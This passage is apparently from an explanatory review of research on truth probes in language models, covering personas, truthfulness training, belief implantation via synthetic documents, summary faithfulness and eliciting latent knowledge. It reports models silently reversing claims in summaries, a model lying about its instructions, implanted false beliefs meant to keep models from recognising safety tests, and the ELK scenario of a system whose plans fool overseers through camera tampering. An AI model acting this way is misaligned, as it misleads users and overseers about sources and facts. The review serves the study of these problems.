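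Here $\bar{s}_{\text{false}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{true}}$ are the model's average scores for ordinary false and true statements. A typical falsehood scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. The lift is how far training moved a group of false statements up this scale:

| Training | False statements scored | Lift in Llama 3.3 70B | Lift in Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | Accepted by the persona | +0.05 | +0.04 |
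| Character training | Accepted by the persona | +0.12 | +0.09 |
| Emergent misalignment | Denying atrocities or praising their perpetrators | +0.28 | +0.15 |

Persona finetuning made Llama speak convincingly as the character but hardly moved the character's false beliefs towards "true", and the model defended them only 14% of the time when challenged. The character-training figures aren't quite comparable, because the Llama figure comes from layer 30 and the character-training figures appear to show how much further accepted falsehoods moved towards "true" than rejected ones. At layer 56, that difference was −0.03 for persona finetuning and +0.20 for character training, so the contrast between the two is real and somewhat larger than the table suggests.

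Emergent misalignment moved claims about history even though the training examples were about medicine. In Llama, it barely moved statements of ordinary fact. The amount of training doesn't explain the gap either. Training a model on the same number of examples (7,049) in the character of Ada Lovelace produced a lift of +0.17, compared with +0.44 for emergent misalignment.

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while this kind of finetuning changes how the model relates harm, authority and truth. The results show that the truth signal can move, but they don't establish that mechanism.

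### False, but Darwin would agree

Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the personas affected the two kinds of falsehood differently. Under a persona prompt, the probe's scores fell for every kind of statement, true ones included. They fell least for the falsehoods that the persona would have accepted. The researchers call the difference a protection gap:

$$\text{gap}=\Delta_{\text{accepted}}-\Delta_{\text{rejected}}$$

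where each $\Delta$ is the change in the probe's average score. In Llama, the gap under a system prompt was +0.86 and was positive for all 15 personas. These are the probe's raw units, so the number can't be compared with the lifts above. Persona finetuning gave a similar gap of +0.93 with the original probe, but at the same layer it disappeared on the calibrated scale when the researchers retrained the probe on the finetuned model. The result for prompting is therefore more secure.

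In Qwen, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap. In Llama, 32 biographical facts about the right person gave a gap of +0.88, but facts about other personas also gave +0.67 and neutral encyclopedia-style facts gave +0.33, so the gap might reflect historical context in general rather than a particular persona. The Llama results are less reliable, however. The researchers trained the probe on plain text, and at layer 30, where they measured these gaps, it ranked true and false statements in chat format no better than chance. The Qwen probe transferred well to chat format.

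A separate probe distinguished accepted falsehoods from rejected ones with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003). This is consistent with a model that tracks sources, since it could record that Darwin believed in the aether without marking the aether as real.

However, the probe may have used an easier distinction, between old scientific theories and made-up events. Many of the accepted falsehoods were abandoned theories, while the rejected ones included invented historical events, so a probe could score well without any information about what Darwin thought.

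### Probes that reward obedience

Sturgeon and colleagues tested statements that somebody else had supplied. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) instead tested answers that the models themselves gave in character. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B to play 15 personas who deny established facts, including a flat-earther, an astrologer and a medieval physician. They kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly and consistently.

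If every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the ordinary prompt, a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both true and false answers after the same persona prompt. In another test, they made truth conflict with obedience. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, where "(13)" is right but breaks the instruction and "[11]" is wrong but follows it.

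The table shows how often five probes would rank a true answer above a false one in Llama. Chance is 50%, and a score near zero means that the probe almost always prefers the false answer:

| Material used to train the probe | Different prompts, % | Same persona prompt, % | False answer obeys the instruction, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 62.8 | 60.7 | 7.0 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 89.9 | 88.5 | 10.5 |
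| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 86.2 | 43.8 | 17.0 |
| Answers to the question "Did you lie?" | 90.1 | 32.8 | 14.1 |
| Chat replies, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 98.0 | 97.6 | 100 |

The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training included prompts that ordered the model to answer wrongly, so truth no longer coincided with obedience or with the most probable answer. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising. Its 97.6% with persona prompts is more informative, because the training examples contained no personas. While Llama spoke as a flat-earther, its activations still separated the assistant's answer from the flat-earther's.

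Sturgeon and colleagues used a probe trained on plain statements. A probe of this type did only a little better than chance with personas here. That matters less because, in their tests, their probe ranked true statements in chat format above false ones 92% of the time at layer 56. The weak result with personas is still a reason to trust the better probe more, and the better probe's results support their main conclusion that prompting a model to play a role leaves its signal for well-known facts largely intact.

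### Why the studies disagree

The results for political claims are more like those for Lampinen and colleagues' topics. Kozlowski and colleagues trained truth probes on uncontroversial facts without a persona, then applied them to 360 contested statements about subjects such as election fraud and climate change. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, one probe's median probability of "true" was 86% with no persona, 98% when the prompt told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat, and well below 50% when the prompt specified a conservative Republican. On uncontroversial facts, the probes mostly stayed accurate under both personas.

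The four studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Main models | What sets the speaker | Claims tested | Where the probe reads | Effect on the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Conversation of several turns | Consciousness, chakras | The answer "Yes" or "No" | Inverts |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 8B | Prompt, biographical facts or finetuning | Beliefs of past eras | End of a statement in the user's turn | Moves a little |
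| von Klinski and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | One-line prompt | Established facts | End of the model's reply | Stays, with a suitable probe |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | One-sentence prompt | Contested political claims | End of the prompt | Follows the persona |

The choice of model can't fully explain these conflicting results. In Gemma 3 27B, where Lampinen and colleagues saw the signal invert, von Klinski and colleagues' probe ranked true answers above false ones at least 90% of the time.

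The signal also depends little on whether the statement is in the user's turn or the model's. Sturgeon and colleagues rescored their statements in the assistant's turn and found no significant change, though they give no figures for this check. Kozlowski and colleagues saw the signal shift before the model had replied, while von Klinski and colleagues read it at the end of the model's reply and could still separate true from false. The signal might still behave differently for a one-word "Yes" or "No" than for a full sentence, but none of the studies compared the two.

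Context length alone doesn't explain the disagreement either. A single sentence moved the signal on political claims, and in Lampinen and colleagues' scripted argument the signal changed direction from one turn to the next. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that extra context generally widened the separation between true and false statements, so adding text doesn't necessarily blur the signal.

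Differences in probe training may explain part of the political result. Kozlowski and colleagues did not train their probes to separate truth from obedience, so the probes may have registered that a conservative claim followed the prompt to respond as a conservative. This explanation works less well for the conversations, because Lampinen and colleagues' signal inverted even though they had included opposite-day prompts in training, much as von Klinski and colleagues included orders to answer wrongly.

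The kind of claim is a more likely explanation. The signal stayed stable for facts that the model reliably got right and shifted for claims that it answered less reliably. Gemma answered only 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly before the conversation began, whereas von Klinski and colleagues had removed every question that the assistant got wrong. The subject itself may matter less than how reliably the model answers questions about it, since their personas included an astrologer and a "quantum manifestation" life coach, whose claims are fairly similar to those about chakras.

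The model's own earlier statements may also matter. By the end of the chakras conversation, Gemma's context, unlike a persona prompt or a list of biographical facts, contained its own apparent endorsements of the claims. *Not One Belief* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, in which a frozen probe's output changed with the answer the model kept after the user spoke again. Both explanations could be right, but Lampinen and colleagues' conversations can't separate them, because their topics were both less certain and already under discussion.

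### When every training document agrees

Finetuning can shift the truth signal without giving the model a character to play. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of synthetic documents about people who use AI chatbots. The sets described the same tasks in the same settings, but each gave users a different main motive: helping others, exploiting others, legitimately advancing themselves, or simply finishing the task.

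The researchers fitted a truth direction on the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish translations, and applied it unchanged to the finetuned copies. In each copy, the account from its own documents scored closer to "true" along this direction than the three rival accounts did. The result also held when they negated the claims, so the direction wasn't just responding to familiar words.

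The probe might still have responded to how probable a sentence was, since training makes claims like those in the documents more probable. A test on Llama makes probability alone a less likely explanation, although Qwen could differ. Von Klinski and colleagues built a probe in almost the same way and used prompts that made false answers more probable than true ones. The probe still ranked the true answer higher 98% of the time.

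This shift was much clearer than the one from training on 300 replies in Darwin's voice. The model can attribute the beliefs in those replies to Darwin. Kumar and colleagues' documents included news articles, research papers and forum threads, and all the documents in a set supported the same account, so the model had no dissenting source to keep separate. The comparison is loose because each set contained about 40 times as many texts as the finetuning data for a persona, and the original model probably had a less settled view of what chatbot users want than of whether the aether exists.

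## What does truthfulness training teach a model?

Developers finetune models on true answers in the hope that the models will also answer other questions truthfully. This training could teach a model the particular facts in the examples. It could also teach the model to imitate a different kind of source, more like an encyclopedia than a forum thread. Or, if the model had been repeating popular answers despite already having better ones, the training could make it more likely to give the better ones.

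Suppose a model is trained on truthful answers about medicine and then tested on geography. If it has learned only facts, its geography answers will stay the same, except where they depend on the medicine. If it has learned to answer as reliable sources do, it will improve wherever its pre-training data shows what those sources say, and it may also pick up their style. If it has become more likely to give the answers it already represents as true, it will improve only where those answers are right. The last two cases are hard to distinguish in practice because most of the right answers a model represents as true come from reliable sources, but they predict different answers when those sources are wrong.

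### The persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, argued that models learn to imitate a kind of source. No single source is right about everything, so a model can't learn a general notion of truth by imitating just one. But reliable sources may share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. If so, grouping them helps a model predict their text, and the group acts as a truthful persona, which by their definition is one consistent with what most experts in a field agree on.

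They tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, using the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote to elicit popular misconceptions. They finetuned Alpaca on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The two sets had no facts in common. Learning that blood type has no influence on personality, for example, doesn't help a model answer whether one day's weather reflects the climate.

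| Finetuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge, % truthful | TruthfulQA, human judges, % truthful | Other misconceptions, human judges, % truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers from TruthfulQA | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers from TruthfulQA | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA (ordinary questions) | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO (ordinary questions) | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

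Learning new facts can't explain these changes, because the improvement also appeared in whole categories that the researchers had left out of training, and a quarter of the training examples worked about as well as all of them. Practice at answering ordinary questions did not help.

The last column, which covers 83 questions from a different benchmark, is less encouraging. The margin of error is about ten points, so the five-point gain after training on true answers could be noise. The fall after training on false answers is too large to be noise.

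Joshi and colleagues also trained a probe to predict, from the question alone, whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. It was at most about 70% accurate. Always predicting an untruthful answer would have been nearly as accurate, since Alpaca answered untruthfully about 61% of the time.

### Arithmetic with two camps

The hypothesis also implies that a model can learn a truthful persona only if the truthful sources in its training data resemble each other. To test this, Joshi and colleagues trained a small transformer on equations that each began with the name of the invented agent who wrote it. Each operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true.

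In one version of the data, truthful agents used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents did so at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each of the main agents was right about some operators and wrong about others, with little overlap between agents. Both versions also included four agents who used only three of the four operators. The researchers tested which meaning the model predicted these agents would give the fourth.

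When agents fall into camps, how an agent uses some operators helps predict how it will use others. Suppose half the agents use the true meaning of each operator 90% of the time, and the other half 10% of the time. If a new agent uses the true meaning once with each of three operators, the odds that it belongs to the truthful half are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, so the chance that it will use the true meaning of a fourth operator is about 90%. If agents are instead right or wrong about each operator independently, the first three don't help predict the fourth, and the chance stays at 50%.

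The trained model behaved much like this. When the data contained camps, it predicted that the most truthful new agent would be right about the fourth operator and the least truthful one would be wrong. Without camps, its predictions showed no clear pattern. It even predicted that the most truthful new agent would be wrong, apparently because the most similar agent in the data was wrong about that operator.

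Probes showed that the model had computed both answers before outputting one. Whichever kind of agent was speaking, the probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time. They recovered the answer to an unrelated operation less than half the time. If large models work in the same way, truthfulness training only has to change which answer they output, though Joshi and colleagues did not test that.

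The problem is easier in the experiment than on the web, since every equation names its author and truthful agents agree on nearly everything. The experiment also provides little evidence about truth itself, because the researchers chose the "true" meanings at random. The model could learn from the equations that there were two camps, but not which one was right.

### The habit of saying "no"

A model could also have produced the TruthfulQA results by learning to contradict the question. The questions invite misconceptions, so the right answer is often "no", as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Contradicting the question would therefore improve a model's score in every category, including those left out of training. The ordinary trivia questions don't rule this out, because their answers are mostly short names and wouldn't teach a model to say "no".

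Later work has shown how strong such cues are. TurnTrout (2025) found in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version with the question hidden. In response, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduced an official version that offers one right and one wrong answer, similar in format and length where possible. A classifier described in *Judging by the Cover* (2026) still identifies the true answers in this version 68.9% of the time without seeing the question, compared with 50% by chance. It uses six surface features of an answer, such as its length and number of negations. Without the negation count, its accuracy is 62.5%.

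Language models learn these cues when researchers finetune them to judge answers. *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. It then tests classifiers on new questions where the false answers have the features that usually go with true ones. Llama-3.2-3B, trained on the full benchmark, was right 26.7% of the time, far worse than guessing. Trained on a cleaned subset, it scored 45.0%.

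Alpaca had to write its answers rather than choose from given options, so these figures don't show how much of its improvement came from a habit of contradicting the question. The weak result on the second set of misconceptions is a reason to suspect that some of it did. A better test would ask the finetuned model about surprising claims that are true, where this habit would produce wrong answers.

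There is better evidence that other traits spread across subjects. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and measured the same behaviour in others. The two rates followed a regular relationship:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the pair of subjects. With invented values of $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe DIY advice 31% of the time. If its rate of unsafe medical advice rose to 84%, its rate of unsafe DIY advice would rise to 54%.

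Sycophancy rates were roughly equal in the trained and untrained subjects. Unsafe advice spread less when the researchers updated only the last few layers, while the usual training settings made little difference to the slope. These results make it more plausible that truthfulness training changes the speaker in general, although Mukherjee and colleagues did not train models to be truthful.

### What sort of character would say that?

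Marks and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to assistants in their persona selection model, which predicts that training an assistant on an answer makes it more like the sort of character who would give that answer. They cite a language model that learned to use archaic bird names and then also gave the number of US states as 38, as a 19th-century speaker might.

Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its instructions secret. The model could learn to say that it doesn't know them, or that it can't share them. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so on this account learning to give it should make the assistant more willing to lie elsewhere.

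A model could also learn to withhold information without portraying a liar. Marks and colleagues imagine a base model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to answer questions well but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could portray a dishonest Alice, or switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob honestly doesn't know about them, but the system as a whole still withholds information it could have given. An outside observer may be unable to tell a change of persona from a reduced readiness to give the information.

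If a character in a story says that water boils at 50 °C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. Choosing a more truthful character fixes only the first kind of mistake, so some false answers would remain.

When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, but then began its reply with "No". Marks and colleagues guess that the model is portraying a character, an assistant who treats simple yes/no questions as tricks. In a later test of the theory that models portray characters, *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants absorb traits from human characters they resemble after finetuning on stories that contain nothing directly about the assistant.

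### Replacing the facts themselves

Truthfulness training on a few hundred answers seems to leave a model's facts mostly alone. To change those, Slocum and colleagues compared three methods on 24 false claims, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. They put the claim in a system prompt, edited the weights directly with a method called AlphaEdit, or finetuned the model on synthetic documents. They then tested how deeply the model believed the claim:

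| Method | Uses the claim in related tasks | Keeps it when challenged | Ordinary truth probe reads it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| Direct weight editing | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually | Usually |

Direct editing often implanted one aspect of a claim without its consequences. Beliefs seem to spread to related questions because the synthetic documents are varied. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much less well on tasks that depended on it indirectly.

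Beliefs from synthetic documents also persisted when the model was told that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. Extra reasoning made almost no difference either. In one case, Qwen3-32B mentioned the common advice to bake cakes at 350 °F, then settled on the implanted 450 °F.

The method was much less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. The researchers also trained a stricter probe to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, then tested it on a claim left out of its training. It caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended. Even when the probe catches a falsehood, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it, because the probe may be detecting some quirk of the synthetic documents.

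Training can therefore change what a model believes, but the method does not favour true claims over false ones. The earlier test with respected and unknown institutions showed that it hardly matters who the documents cite. A model's protection against false claims comes from the rest of its knowledge, and is weakest when the claim is plausible.

### Making the prompt feel like memory

Training on synthetic documents requires a new run for every set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid this by training one model to believe whatever appeared between special tags in its prompt. They wanted to use this in safety tests, because a model might behave differently if it knew it was being tested.

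They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the tags. They then gave the model new false facts and counted the responses that used the fact without mentioning the tags or the prompt. A response like "the provided facts say that Apple was founded in 1995" counted as a failure. For most purposes that would be a good answer, because it uses the claim and gives its source.

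On simple questions, the share of successful responses rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. One model reasoned, "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates", though the claim had just appeared in its prompt.

The beliefs were weaker than those from training on a single fact. The model gave them up more often when a user said that reliable sources disagreed, and it did worse on questions that assumed the true fact. Reinforcement learning that penalised any mention of the prompt, even in the model's reasoning, made the beliefs more resistant to a user's objections. But Sutradhar and Roger point out that this training might only have taught the model not to mention the prompt.

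The researchers looked for hidden disbelief by translating the model's activations into the words they point towards. When the original model read a false fact in the tags, words like "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the trained model, these words appeared no more for false facts than for true ones. This is some evidence that training changed more than the model's wording. But the larger Qwen3.6-27B, trained on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, mostly followed the tags and said it was doing so. It used the new facts about 90% of the time, and did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

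Training a model on a single false fact had a side effect that makes it harder to separate changing facts from changing the speaker. When the researchers asked whether invented entities such as Hogwarts were real, the model was worse at telling real things from fictional ones, even though the false fact had nothing to do with them. The model trained on many tagged facts kept most of this ability.

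### Summaries that correct the source

Post-training can also make a model misreport a claim that it rejects. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for their main claim. In one version of each pair the claim agreed with what models hold, and in the other it conflicted. Each document presented its claim as the conclusion of a large study. The researchers asked 22 models and training checkpoints for summaries and measured

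$$\text{gap}=F_{\text{agrees}}-F_{\text{conflicts}}$$

where $F$ is the share of summaries that report the claim faithfully. A summary still counts as faithful if the model adds a separate note saying that it disagrees.

When simply asked for a summary, models were less faithful to claims they disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was faithful 99.0% of the time when it agreed with the claim and 66.7% when it didn't. Larger models often had larger gaps. The gap was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 26.1 for the 70-billion version. There was almost no gap on political, moral and other questions where models have no firm view.

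Models also differed in how they failed. On documents about health, science and social bias, Claude Sonnet mostly refused to write the summary, which a reader would notice. Tülu 3 70B, an open model, often reported the opposite of what the document said without telling the reader. This became common after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses:

| Tülu 3 70B, same subjects | After finetuning on example answers, % | After preference training, % |
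|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90.9 | 36.3 |
| Claim softened | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Claim silently reversed | 6.2 | 46.9 |

Zahraei and colleagues attribute much of the gap in these subjects to safety data. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model again without that data, the gap there shrank by 7.5 points. The gap across all subjects fell only from 21.8 to 20.2, so most of it must have other causes. One is probably that models use their own knowledge to correct factual and mathematical errors.

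Silent reversal may also be rare outside the experiment. It happened twice in 4,592 responses to real posts containing health misinformation. Given a plain request, the models still represented between 37% and 46% of the posts unfaithfully, mostly by softening the claims.

Some of that softening is reasonable. The researchers counted it as a failure when a model changed "confirmed" to "claims", though a careful journalist might make the same change when reporting a dubious study. The change makes the source sound less certain than it was, but it doesn't mislead the reader about what the source concluded.

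### Can a truthful model report falsehoods?

In principle, a model can assert only truths and also report sources accurately. "The study concludes that the vaccine causes cancer" is a true sentence if that is what the study concludes. The model has to attribute the claim to its source, and it can add that the study is wrong.

Truthfulness training can discourage faithful reporting if it doesn't distinguish between asserting a claim and reporting that someone else made it. Suppose a grader checks each claim in a response against an encyclopedia. A faithful summary of a study with false conclusions will score worse than one that quietly corrects them. A model trained this way learns to avoid repeating falsehoods, even when someone asks what a source falsely claimed.

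Real training signals are less crude than that. Zahraei and colleagues used the reward model from Tülu 3's training to score pairs of faithful and unfaithful summaries. It gave the faithful summary the higher score in 97.4% of pairs on subjects where models have no firm view, but in only 78.6% on safety-related subjects, where models were most likely to change the claim.

Instructions helped less here than they did with models that fact-checked users' beliefs. An instruction to report the source faithfully improved most of the models but made five of fifteen worse. Before the instruction, Gemma 3 12B had often repeated the claim accurately and then added a disclaimer. The instruction banned outside opinions, so the model could no longer report the claim and also state its disagreement, and its faithfulness on health and social topics fell by 26 points. Changing the training worked better.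 The researchers rebuilt the preference pairs so that faithful summaries of false claims counted as the better response, and the overall gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7.

### When the trusted sources are wrong

In the town example, 70% of the documents follow source A and give 1820 as the founding date, and the rest follow source B and give 1850. Suppose A is right about nearly everything else, but the town was founded in 1850. A developer then finetunes the model on true answers about other subjects.

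If the model learns only those answers, it will still favour 1820 by 70 to 30. If it learns to answer as reliable sources would, it will favour 1820 more strongly, so training on only true answers will have made this answer worse. If it becomes more willing to say what it believes, it will switch to 1850 only if something inside it marks 1850 as correct. The probes in the arithmetic experiment found both answers in the model, but storing an answer doesn't mark it as correct.

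Other knowledge could supply one. The model might have read an 1830 survey that describes the site as empty farmland and worked out that A must be wrong. The belief-depth tests partly support this, since implanted claims were fragile when they clashed with much other knowledge. But a wrong founding date clashes with very little, so if every trusted source repeats the mistake, the model may defend 1820 in an argument and encode it as true.

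Models can also treat a true claim as suspect because it sounds wrong. When Zahraei and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet to reason before summarising, it faithfully reported only 42.4% of the claims it should have agreed with, down from 99.0%. They attribute the drop to suspicion of correct but counterintuitive claims. The model often treated documents containing such claims as parody or a thought experiment.

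Accurate reporting matters most when sources conflict. A reader who learns that source A gives 1820 and source B gives 1850 can look for the survey and find the error. If a model changes B's date to 1820 in its summary because A is usually right, the reader loses the only clue that the date is disputed.

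## Can a model's own belief be told apart from the views it represents?

Suppose a model has read the 1830 survey and inferred that source A's founding date for the town, 1820, must be wrong. Its developers trust A, so training the model on their answers would teach it to give that date, even though they would rather have the model's own conclusion. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows instead of what a human or source would say.

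### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the problem using an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans keep the diamond safe, but in others a thief takes it and tampers with the camera so that the video looks just as good. The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly, but nobody watching the video would know about it.

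One remedy is to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about the diamond. People supply the training answers for cases simple enough for them to understand. Two different kinds of reporter would get all of these cases right. The *direct translator* translates the information in the predictor's internal state into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when people most need the reporter.

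If the labels contain mistakes, training favours the human simulator. Suppose the video misleads the labellers in 10 of 1,000 cases. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990. If the labels were all correct, both would match all 1,000, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training will produce the human simulator, but they want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method that has a plausible way to fail.

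Language models make this harder because they learn to predict text by many people with different beliefs. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, point out that features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would all help a model predict text from the internet. A probe could pick up any of them. Labels on well-known facts rule out a flat-earther's beliefs, but not those of a well-informed expert. If the expert's view differs from the model's on one question in 1,000, then 200 randomly chosen questions have an 82% chance of including no disagreement. Where the two disagree, human labels will probably match the expert's view.

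### A search without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels. They reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other features in a model would share. If "yes" is the true answer to a question, "no" must be false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations with this structure.

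The researchers wrote out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the model's activations for both. They subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the answer word alone. They then trained a linear probe to minimise

$$\left[p(\text{yes})-\left(1-p(\text{no})\right)\right]^2+\min\left(p(\text{yes}),p(\text{no})\right)^2$$

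averaged over the questions. Here $p(\text{yes})$ is the probability the probe gives to the "Yes" version being true, and $p(\text{no})$ is the same for the "No" version. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving everything 50%:

| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
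| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Burns and colleagues got an answer from the probe by averaging $p(\text{yes})$ and $1-p(\text{no})$. The top row gives 0.85, so the answer is "yes". The bottom row has the same loss but gives the opposite answer, because the loss doesn't distinguish a truth detector from a falsehood detector. The researchers used whichever reading scored higher on the test questions, so no probe could score below 50%.

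"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten datasets of film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and similar tasks. The averages exclude one model because it had already trained on most of the datasets. For the other five, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%.

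A more interesting test for eliciting latent knowledge began the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on the same model's activations scored 82.1% without the wrong answers and 83.8% with them. In this one case, the activations still contained right answers that the model had stopped giving.

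### The probe that found Alice

Farquhar and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, then proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Take any property $h$ that is either 1 or 0 for each question, and suppose a probe outputs

$$p(\text{yes})=h,\qquad p(\text{no})=1-h$$

Suppose a film review is positive but Alice thinks it is negative. A probe for the truth gives 1 to "positive" and 0 to "negative", and a probe for Alice's opinion gives 0 and 1. Both probes have zero loss, because in each case the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0.

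The property can even be meaningless, such as whether the text contains the word "banana". A probe that detects only that word gives the same output for both versions of a question, so its loss is high. But a probe that combines "banana" with the answer word can give opposite outputs for the two versions and reach zero loss. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe could express them or that training would find them.

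The researchers tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model from 2022. They added "Banana" to the end of half the film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. CCS then did no better than chance at predicting whether a review was positive. Many of its probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead predicted the added word with 100% accuracy.

In a more natural version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, and asked what the model thought. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but mostly failed to predict the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

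Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that the probe may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched. The prompt contained Alice's "positive" or "negative" and then the answer's "positive" or "negative", so a probe that only compared the two words would get the same score. This explanation is simpler than concluding that the probe had found the model's representation of Alice's belief.

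Another experiment avoids this problem because Alice doesn't state her opinion of the final example. In the prompt, Alice disliked capitalism and sorted texts by topic, always correctly except when the text was about a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give. This is better evidence that the model represents her viewpoint, though a probe could also produce her answer by combining the right answer with a signal for "this is about a company".

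Even without a distracting character, CCS depended on the wording of the prompt. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA improved when the prompt asked for literal answers that avoid common myths. A developer who doesn't know the right answers has no principled way to choose between such prompts.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to CCS's assumption that truth is the most prominent difference left between the two versions once the answer word is removed. Better normalisation might solve this for "banana", but it is less likely to do so for a simulated expert, whose beliefs are as consistent as the model's own.

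### Truthful Alice and mistaken Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created models that knowingly, or at least predictably, give wrong answers. They finetuned eight open models on each of 12 datasets, training them to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he thinks 25 + 31 is 66.

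The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the right answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either one. They then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two can differ, to see which one each probe had learned.

They scored each probe by how often it would rank a true example above a false one, then compared it with a floor and a ceiling:

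$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on right answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, a labelled probe given both versions of each question, recovered 89% of the gap between the two scores.

In a harder test, the probes trained only on Alice's easiest questions and had to judge Bob's hardest ones. This stands in for a future in which people can check only the easy cases. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79, which recovers about three quarters of the gap:

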